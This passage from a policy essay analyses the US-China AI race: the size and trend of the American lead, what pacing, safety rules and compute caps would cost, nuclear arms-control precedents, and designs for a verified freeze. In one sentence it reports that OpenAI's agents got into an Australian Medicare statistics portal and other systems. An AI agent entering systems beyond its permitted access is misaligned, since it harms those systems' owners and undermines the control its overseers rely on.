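Most of what officials have said about the lead concerns the US stopping alone. In mid-September, Trump responded to Amodei's first essay with a series of posts declaring that whoever wins AI wins, according to Leavy. On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. At about the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Johnson and Bessent from Reuters reports.

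David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, cited the July release of Kimi K3 as an argument against regulation and bans on data centres. In office he had also opposed worldwide controls on chip sales. Astral Codex Ten points out that these positions are inconsistent, since selling China advanced chips would shrink the American lead far more than safety rules would. Bessent has been more consistent. In late July he called Chinese distillation "IP theft", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

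Johnson's objection applies to a unilateral pause but not to a verified freeze, which would also bind China. Trump's slogan applies to both, since a president who expects to win has a reason to refuse any freeze.

Officials have been more open to talking with China than these remarks suggest. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), Gewirtz and Sheehan think neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss. Hal Brands, in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), argues that any American slowdown needs matching restraint from China.

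Newspaper commentary often fails to distinguish between the two policies. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that a "nuclear-style freeze" would give Beijing the advantage, although the nuclear freeze that campaigners proposed in the 1980s would have applied to both superpowers. Thiessen's main argument comes from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Brose says that a country could catch up in missiles by building more, but could never catch up with a rival whose AI keeps improving itself.

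The record so far doesn't show a growing lead. Chinese models were fourteen months behind in May 2024 and about five months behind in July 2026. Automated research could make future leads harder to close, but that would help the United States, which is ahead now. It would then have a strong reason never to fall behind, but less reason to fear slowing down while it stayed ahead.

### The argument that America can afford to slow down

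Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and asks how much pacing would harm national security. Pacing might mean capping the compute that companies use for research while letting them keep selling their existing models. Parrack thinks the harm would be acceptable because America's advantage lies mainly in compute, where its lead is worth years, rather than in research, where it is worth a few months.

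The calculation starts from a nine-to-one US lead in compute. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research. If the United States uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 of its 9 units left to run AI for companies, government and the armed forces. That is 17 times the 0.5 units China has left.

If the compute lead is *R*, China puts a share *h* of its compute into research, and the United States matches that amount, the ratio of American to Chinese compute left for use is (*R* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). This ratio depends heavily on *h*. If China put 80 per cent into research, it would rise to 41, even though the United States would have slightly less compute left for use than before. The ratio is therefore less useful than the share of American compute needed to match China's research, which is only about 6 per cent.

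Matching China's research would not preserve the model lead, though, because China also copies. Parrack suggests that the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China to extend its lead. The table shows a test of this idea, using Gan's diffusion rate and the square-root rule for research speed, and assuming that China puts half its compute into research. Each lag is where the gap would eventually settle.

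| US research compute, relative to China's | Share of US compute needed | Compute left for use, US to China | Calendar lag | Calendar lag if diffusion is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6% | 17 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 11% | 16 to 1 | 2.8 months | 5.5 months |
| 3 times | 17% | 15 to 1 | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 9 times | 50% | 9 to 1 | 6.3 months | 12.5 months |

If the United States had twice China's research compute, its lead would shrink to less than three months unless it also reduced copying. But the table supports the broader claim that the United States can slow down without losing much of its lead. Cutting research from half of its compute to a sixth would slow its research by about 42 per cent and shorten its eventual lead by only 2.3 months.

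Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap close to this. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the figures, and no more than 15 per cent of the compute could go to research that makes models more capable. On the same assumptions, the United States would still have 2.7 times China's research compute and a lead of almost four months. They estimate that the cap would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year if it began in January 2027. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and would use the time to set up a longer-lasting agreement.

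Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow companies much, because accidents slow them down too. In 2026 OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, among other systems, and it has warned more than 100 organisations about their behaviour. The argument is reasonable for one company, but the others kept working while OpenAI stopped, so the country as a whole lost less time than OpenAI did.

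A better argument is that pacing gives laboratories time to improve their security. Parrack notes that the laboratories are not on course to keep out a hostile government.

### How much a slower pace would have to reduce the risk

The earlier worked example shows why it matters how much a leader gives up by pacing. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of ending ahead values racing at 82.8 if the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and at 69 if the risk is 25 per cent. Suppose pacing forgoes benefits worth 2.

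| Chance of ending ahead if the US paces | Risk must fall from 10% to | Risk must fall from 25% to |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Not worth it at any level | 15.5% |
| 88% | 6.2% | 21.5% |

If pacing lowers the chance of ending ahead by ten percentage points, a leader who puts the risk at 10 per cent should refuse it, even if it would remove the risk completely. If pacing lowers that chance by only two points, as Parrack's argument implies, a fairly small improvement in safety justifies it. Two people can therefore agree that the lead is growing and still disagree about pacing, because they differ about how great the danger is or how much of the lead pacing would use up.

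### How a paced lead could disappear

Parrack considers three ways the argument might fail: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling compute would do a lot of damage, because the United States has no national AI project. A leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival could match that rival's research using a seventh of its own compute, if the rival spends half of its compute on research. But AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the compute in a single project is what counts. It puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10 per cent, Google's at about 15 per cent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent.

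China has about 10 per cent of AI compute. If Beijing put half of that into one research project, OpenAI would need between half and all of its compute to keep up, and Google would need a third. These shares are rough and somewhat old, but pooling would clearly remove most of the slack that lets a single company keep pace using little of its compute. American companies would then have to combine some of their research too, or speed up. Merging the compute of many Chinese companies would take time and be hard to hide, so the United States would probably have some warning.

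A failure of export controls would be worse. To keep three times China's research compute, the United States needs 17 per cent of its total compute at a nine-to-one lead and 38 per cent at four to one, the ratio for 2030 if controls leak and Chinese chip production also catches up. In late 2025 Astral Codex Ten cited an Institute for Progress projection that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about 1.7 times as much if the United States allowed sales of advanced chips to China. If the lead in total compute also fell to 1.7 to one, the United States would need 88 per cent of its compute to keep the same research advantage, so it could hardly slow down.

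If the United States aims for a small lead, it is likely to lose it by accident. The margin of error for Kimi K3's ability was nearly four months of progress, so a government trying to stay four months ahead might already be level. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equal, the United States could still run nine times as much AI as China, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that a shortage of compute hurts China more in deploying AI widely than in training a single model.

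That advantage depends on using the compute well. Astral Codex Ten expects China to be strongest at applying AI in factories and weapons, so nine times the compute may produce much less than nine times the useful work. The extra compute would also help little if China's models became clearly better. But a cap on research compute is easy to reverse, because chips that serve customers can go back to research, although the lost months of research can't be recovered.

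### What safety rules would cost

Ordinary safety rules use up far less of the lead than pacing does. In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of the rules that American legislators were then considering. These rules would mostly have required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

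Two non-profit organisations that did similar tests had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do the same, about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost to about 1 per cent of the training cost. He added another 1 per cent for later rules, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold compute lead to about 9.8-fold.

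He estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. The lost compute is therefore worth log₁₀(10 / 9.8), or 0.9 per cent, of that time, which is three to six days. Even if Alexander's cost estimates are ten times too low, the rules would shorten the lead by about one to two months.

This answers people who oppose any safety regulation because of China, but it doesn't show that stronger measures would take little time off the US lead. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would shorten the lead by about two months, and the cap on research compute would shorten it by about a year. Alexander treats a pause separately, because most of its advocates want one that also binds China. He also thinks some safety rules could help the United States compete, because chips that report their location are harder to smuggle and secure data centres keep out Chinese spies.

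### Will the lead keep growing?

The evidence for a growing lead is much stronger for compute than for models. At the end of July, McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that China was six to eight months behind and "not falling further behind". On 5 October Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months and said that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. These estimates are judgements, and they differ too little to show a trend.

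More compute doesn't guarantee a growing model lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that laboratories with little compute can catch up only through improvements that help them much more than they help rivals with more compute. A new method that benefits both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. Distillation from American models can help laboratories catch up because it mainly benefits those that are behind. The model lead is therefore likely to grow only if the United States keeps both chips and model outputs away from Chinese companies, as it began trying to do more seriously in November.

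Anthropic's plan and McGuire's strategy both depend on the model lead growing. Parrack's argument requires only a large, lasting compute lead. A government could therefore reasonably doubt that the model lead is growing and still conclude that its compute lead allows it to slow down.

### Would a leader that waits ever stop?

Many people who want to race say that a larger lead will make caution possible later. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that every month of lead matters for safety, and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation. But it is hard to know when the lead is large enough. While it grows, people who want to race can argue that slowing down a year later would leave a better margin, and if it starts to shrink, they can say that stopping has become too dangerous. Neither Anthropic's paper nor McGuire's article specifies a lead at which the United States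 should slow down.

The gain from waiting also gets smaller. If controls hold and the compute lead rises from 9-fold to 28-fold by the end of 2028, Gan's formulas imply that the United States could pause for about 16 months before China caught up, compared with about 10 now, once the model lead had adjusted to the larger compute lead. Two years of racing would therefore add five to six months to a pause. That is a poor trade if the most dangerous models arrive during those two years, and Anthropic expects transformative AI within that period.

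Waiting to slow down might make safety research more useful, because researchers would have stronger models to study. China might also become more willing to negotiate. But the United States may never use its lead to slow down, just as it kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union.

One way to avoid this is to base the decision on what the models can do rather than on the size of the lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes an if-then rule. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff from that work to deploying AI or making automated research safer. This rule could still fail if officials raised the thresholds whenever companies came close. But they would have to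 do so openly, whereas a leader waiting for a bigger lead can keep waiting without announcing it.

### Signs that should change the assessment

An analyst who favours racing because the lead is growing should move towards slowing down if:

- **AI systems take over more of the research.** The danger then comes sooner, and there is less time to use a lead that arrives in 2028.
- **Export controls start to bite.** If Chinese releases keep slipping after the November rule takes full effect in February 2027, pacing will use up less of the lead.
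- **China slows down when America does.** If American companies release models more slowly and Chinese progress also slows, diffusion matters as much as Gan assumes, and the United States can slow down for longer. *America First* notes that companies could delay public releases without slowing their internal work by as much. That would test the effect cheaply, though it would not reduce the dangers inside the laboratories.
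- **Someone steals a leading model.** Security should then come before speed.

An analyst who favours slowing down should shift towards racing if Beijing starts to pool its companies' compute, if the United States resumes large sales of advanced chips to China, or if Chinese models keep improving at the same rate while American research slows. The case for slowing down also weakens if the extra months produce no useful safety research, because the United States would give up part of its lead and face the same danger later.

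If the calendar lag, measured just after each major Chinese release, falls twice in a row, the model lead is probably shrinking. The main assumption behind plans that depend on a growing model lead would then no longer hold, even if America's compute lead were still growing.

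## What a shrinking lead recommends: freezing early, and whether China would agree

A government that expects its lead to shrink has two reasons to seek a freeze soon. A freeze at today's levels would preserve an advantage that may otherwise disappear, and the United States can probably get better terms while it is still ahead. But China would have to agree, and it has grounds to wait for the same two reasons.

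Another case for freezing early doesn't depend on who is ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The paper argues that a freeze gets harder to check the longer governments wait, because AI chips spread to more places and governments may start building large secret AI sites, which probably don't exist yet. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones.

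### What the leader can ask for

The earlier example can show how much bargaining power a leader loses as its rival catches up. Suppose again that racing carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe and the other values are unchanged. Each country will sign a freeze only if the terms make it at least as valuable to that country as racing.

| US chance of ending ahead by racing | US chance of ending ahead under a freeze that both would sign |
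|---|---|
| 90% | 72–91% |
| 70% | 57–75% |
| 50% | 41–59% |

As America's chance of winning a race falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the best terms it could hope for fall from 91 to 59 per cent. This supports negotiating early. But the range of terms both sides could accept is about 18 percentage points wide in every row, so they have as much room for a deal when one side is far ahead as when they are level.

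Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, argue instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the rival ten miles away, should probably run. If both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

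Their argument relies on aversion to risk, which the worked example leaves out. The outcome is most uncertain when the odds are even, with a variance nearly three times as high as when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If both governments would give something up to avoid a gamble, a close race does widen the range of acceptable terms.

They also have a different deal in mind, a truce that would give both countries transformative AI at about the same time. If we treat this tie as an even chance for each side, both countries in the example would accept it only if the American chance of winning a race is between 38 and 62 per cent. A shrinking lead therefore makes an agreement easier to reach but worse for the United States.

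Goldstein and Salib accept that, in a race with momentum, a country that is clearly winning may be right to race harder. Near a tie, extra effort achieves little because the rival can match it. So a leader that is losing ground has less to gain from trying to win its lead back.

### Three American leads in nuclear weapons

The United States faced this choice in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. That June, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

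The largest lead the United States has had over a rival in a major weapon was its early monopoly on the atomic bomb, and that lead did not produce an agreement with the Soviet Union. The two sides disagreed about who should act first, because whichever did would be exposed if the other stopped halfway. The same problem would arise in AI if the United States offered to give up its lead only after China had opened all its data centres to inspection. One difference is that the United States could have handed over or destroyed its few bombs, whereas researchers would keep the knowledge behind an AI lead.

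The 1963 test ban went better. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Eight days later the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American technological superiority. He said it would confine Soviet testing to underground sites, where tests were harder and more expensive and where the United States had more experience. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

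So a follower may accept a treaty that the leader openly describes as a way to stay ahead. But this treaty restricted very little. The Soviet Union already led in very large bombs, as McNamara acknowledged, and it could still build as many missiles as it liked. By about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Both countries carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before.

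Verification was also much easier than it would be for AI. Countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, which they can't do with a training run. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, and the negotiators failed to ban them. The United States had wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

The best historical argument for freezing early comes from MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States first tested them in August 1968 and began talks with the Soviet Union on limiting strategic arms in November 1969. It began deploying MIRVs in June 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any.

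In April 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections, but not their production. It had already tested its own, so it could have kept building and storing them, while the Soviet Union could never have tested any. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. That would have let it catch up, and the Americans had no good way to check production. Each proposal favored the country that made it, and the talks produced no agreement on MIRVs.

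The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. American officials defended the gap by pointing to their lead in warheads. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them about two years later. Its largest missile could carry up to ten warheads, while the American Minuteman III carried three. By the late 1970s, many American strategists feared that the Soviet missiles could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks for Nixon, told reporters he wished he had thought harder about "the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970.

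The American lead in MIRVs, which let one missile carry warheads to several targets, lasted about five years. MIRVs then became a serious threat to the United States, because the Soviet Union had bigger missiles to put them on. China's larger industrial base could give it a similar advantage if the two countries' AI were equally good. But we don't know that Moscow would have accepted a fairer ban on MIRVs. Such a ban would also have been easier to accept than a freeze on AI, since MIRVs have no civilian use and each side could watch the other's missile tests.

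These cases fit Goldstein and Salib's claim better than the idea that a large lead brings good terms. The largest lead, in 1946, brought no agreement, and the first limits on missiles came when the two countries were roughly level. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only three cases and parity wasn't the only change. By 1972 each side could also count the other's missile silos by satellite, without sending inspectors.

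### How American slowdown talk looks from Beijing

Chinese commentators already suspect the United States wants a slowdown because it is losing its lead. In Qi's article for the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says a country that finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". Ma doubts any American company will really slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calls the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming advantage.

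Ma's remark is the argument for freezing early, as seen by the country that is behind. An American politician who tells voters that a freeze would preserve the US lead will confirm Ma's suspicion. McNamara could make that argument in 1963 because Moscow had already signed the test ban treaty.

China also has a historical reason for suspicion. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes an exchange in Beijing, where its author told a Chinese counterpart how the Americans and Soviets slowly built nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic published its 2028 paper, which called for tighter chip controls, during the two presidents' meeting in May. Afterwards, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell advanced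 technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

China's leaders can distrust American motives and still fear AI. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that the party probably sees a rushed American model as the greatest danger because it thinks it has its own companies under control. At the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. A government that thinks this way might accept a freeze for its own safety, even if the freeze didn't help it in the race.

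Before the talks planned for September, China's state broadcaster published two conditions for discussing AI with the United States, and many observers took them as Beijing's position. The two sides would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules bind its own companies equally. The think tank says the second condition has mostly been met already. The US government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, but it has not restricted Chinese open-weight models.

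A country that wants a freeze to keep its lead will find the first condition much harder to meet. If American negotiators insist that each side stay at its present level, they bring the competition into the security talks. They could avoid this by proposing the same ceiling for both countries.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the talks, said at the time of the May summit that two dangers needed the leaders' attention, the use of AI as a weapon and runaway AI. But on 8 September he ruled out stopping: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress noted that, at least in theory, this objection would disappear if China agreed to pause too. Before the talks, Washington floated a modest plan for laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information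 about AI cyberattacks.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The channel resembles the "AI red phone" that the Center for American Progress had listed first among five goals for the talks. The second goal was to agree on what kind of threat would require both sides to slow down, and a freeze would also need that agreement.

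The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. On the same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

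Nothing the two governments have agreed so far affects the American lead. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and insisted that American laboratories must stay ahead. A hotline and a rule about human involvement weaken neither side's position, which is probably why the governments could agree to them. They are little evidence of whether the two countries could agree on limits that affect the race. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

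### Trading throttling for pacing

Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject permanent second place. In October 2026 they therefore proposed that the United States offer a deal limiting the pace of AI development in both countries, and be prepared to slow China's AI development if it refuses, most obviously through export controls on chips.

A threat like this could work in the example. If China has an even chance of winning a race with a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 45 to it. A freeze that gives China a 35 per cent chance of ending ahead is worth only 40.6, so China would refuse it. If throttling would cut China's chance of winning to 30 per cent, racing would be worth only 33, and China should sign. The United States could then get better terms than its position in the race would justify.

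However, the threat has to depend on what China does. The United States tightened its chip rules in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and there is no sign that it asked for pacing in return. Once it has imposed most of the available controls, it has less left to threaten and has to offer relief instead. It is unclear how much China would concede for that relief. Bessent says that Chinese companies have placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence. They might want chip-making tools or rented computing power much more.

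Relief would also reduce the American compute lead. China could stop pacing at any time, and the United States couldn't take back the chips it had already delivered. Granting relief in small instalments, each after a successful inspection, would limit that risk.

*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) raises the more basic objection that tighter controls make Chinese companies more dependent on scarce resources, which gives them a stronger reason to follow their government's priorities. Throttling could then make China more determined to pursue AI, even with fewer resources. China could also respond with its own controls, for instance on rare earths, where it dominates production. The proposal is most convincing if the controls have already hurt Chinese companies badly. Reports of delayed models in November suggest this may be starting to happen.

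### Terms that might satisfy both

A freeze that holds each country at its present level is the best version for the United States and the one China is most likely to reject. Under most of the alternatives, the United States would give up some or all of its lead.

The smallest concession would be to cap both countries' models at the level of the best existing one. By the earlier estimates, Chinese companies would need about seven to ten months to reach it. The United States would lose its model lead but keep its compute lead as insurance. If the agreement ended when the two countries' models were level and the United States still had nine times as much compute, Gan's formulas imply that it would be about four and a half months ahead again a year later. Chinese officials could make the same calculation and would probably ask for limits on chips.

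Finke considers this kind of ceiling, a limit on training compute that rises in steps when certain conditions are met. Governments could raise it once experts agree that development is safe, for example, or simply on a set date. Finke thinks that a country with a large lead can accept conditions that track the real danger closely, even if they are harder to verify. If so, a country with a small lead would need simpler conditions that both sides can check. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A compute limit would not stop progress completely, because training data and algorithms would keep improving.

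The MIRI draft is meant to close that gap by restricting research as well. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek's R1, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside a monitored site. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

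The restrictions on research exist because better algorithms would soon make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after five years developers could match a banned run of 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²¹, too few to require monitoring.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States could keep using existing models that are safe, including any that are better than China's, but it could not improve them or use its extra chips to train larger ones. The restrictions might last for decades. China would start as an equal, since the two countries would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. These terms could appeal to a US government that thinks the danger is extreme, but they make little sense for one that mainly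 wants to preserve its lead.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would also end the American lead, but it allows development to continue. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation and not a forecast. In its scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor, explains the main steps:

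1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and find the existing ones. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.
3. After a pause in training, they let companies resume under a common capability ceiling, which they raise at the same rate in both countries.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at models about as capable as the best human experts, and use those models to work on safety.

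According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, frontier companies would also have to publish their algorithms when training resumes. The United States therefore could not keep a lead in either models or methods.

The AI Futures Project expects China to agree partly because China is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China sees things this way. China leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity, and its leaders may not believe that a rival eight months ahead in AI is about to dominate them. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China catches up, it will have less reason to want the deal but the United States will have more. That is a fair reply, but it means each country will be keenest on a tie when the other is least interested.

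The review also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a risky new training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it. Meanwhile, each side could destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own as a result. The country whose economy relied more on AI would have more to fear from this, and that could well be the United States.

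Goldstein and Salib's earlier proposal would have the US give up the most. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because both countries would lose AI's huge civilian benefits. They suggest merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint laboratory better than any other in the world. It would build a single model and adapt it for each country. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader can let the follower catch up instantly. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

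| Terms | US model lead | US compute lead |
|---|---|---|
| Each side stays at its present level | Kept | Keeps changing unless the freeze covers chips |
| Common ceiling at the best existing model | Gone within about a year | Kept unless the freeze covers chips |
| MIRI draft | Limited to existing models | No use for large training runs |
| Plan A | Gone | Under joint control and audit |
| Joint laboratory | Gone at once | Mostly gone, since compute for running models is split equally |

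If the United States expects China to catch up, the common ceiling looks like its best offer. The United States would give up a lead it expects to lose anyway in return for a verified limit on both countries, and it would keep its compute lead in case the agreement failed. If it expected its lead to grow, it would be giving up much more. The ceiling is also easier to defend as a safety measure because it sets the same limit for everyone.

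### When inspection is itself a threat

All of these agreements require inspections, and inspections can make a country less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what they see may also help its enemies defeat it. If any inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance would also reveal too much, the two countries will keep arming, even if both would prefer a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the access needed to prove that the regime had disarmed could also expose it to attack.

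Satellites helped in the 1970s because they could count missile silos without revealing much else. They could not count the warheads inside each missile. Similarly, they can find a large AI data centre but can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Checking that requires access to the building, the chips or the software.

The United States would mainly worry about its secrets. An inspector checking that a laboratory isn't training a better model may learn how it trained the last one. Suppose China is about ten months from catching up, as Gan's formula implies for a nine-to-one compute lead, and inspections make copying 50% faster. A secret Chinese programme would then need less than nine months, so the inspections would have cut more than a month from the lead they were meant to protect.

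China would probably worry more about attack. A complete list of its data centres would identify targets for sabotage and show exactly how far behind China is in compute. If the country that is behind relies on its rival not knowing how strong it is, it loses that protection when it lets inspectors in.

The more of its lead in models the United States tries to keep, the harder a freeze will be to verify, because the United States will have more secrets to protect and China will have a stronger reason to look for them. Under Plan A, companies publish their algorithms, so inspectors have much less to steal.

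Better technology could reduce the conflict. Scher and colleagues want chips to include tamper-resistant mechanisms that show how the chips are being used, so that fewer inspectors have to visit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that suitable monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. A freeze before then would have to rely on inspectors inside the data centres, the kind of access both sides have most reason to fear.
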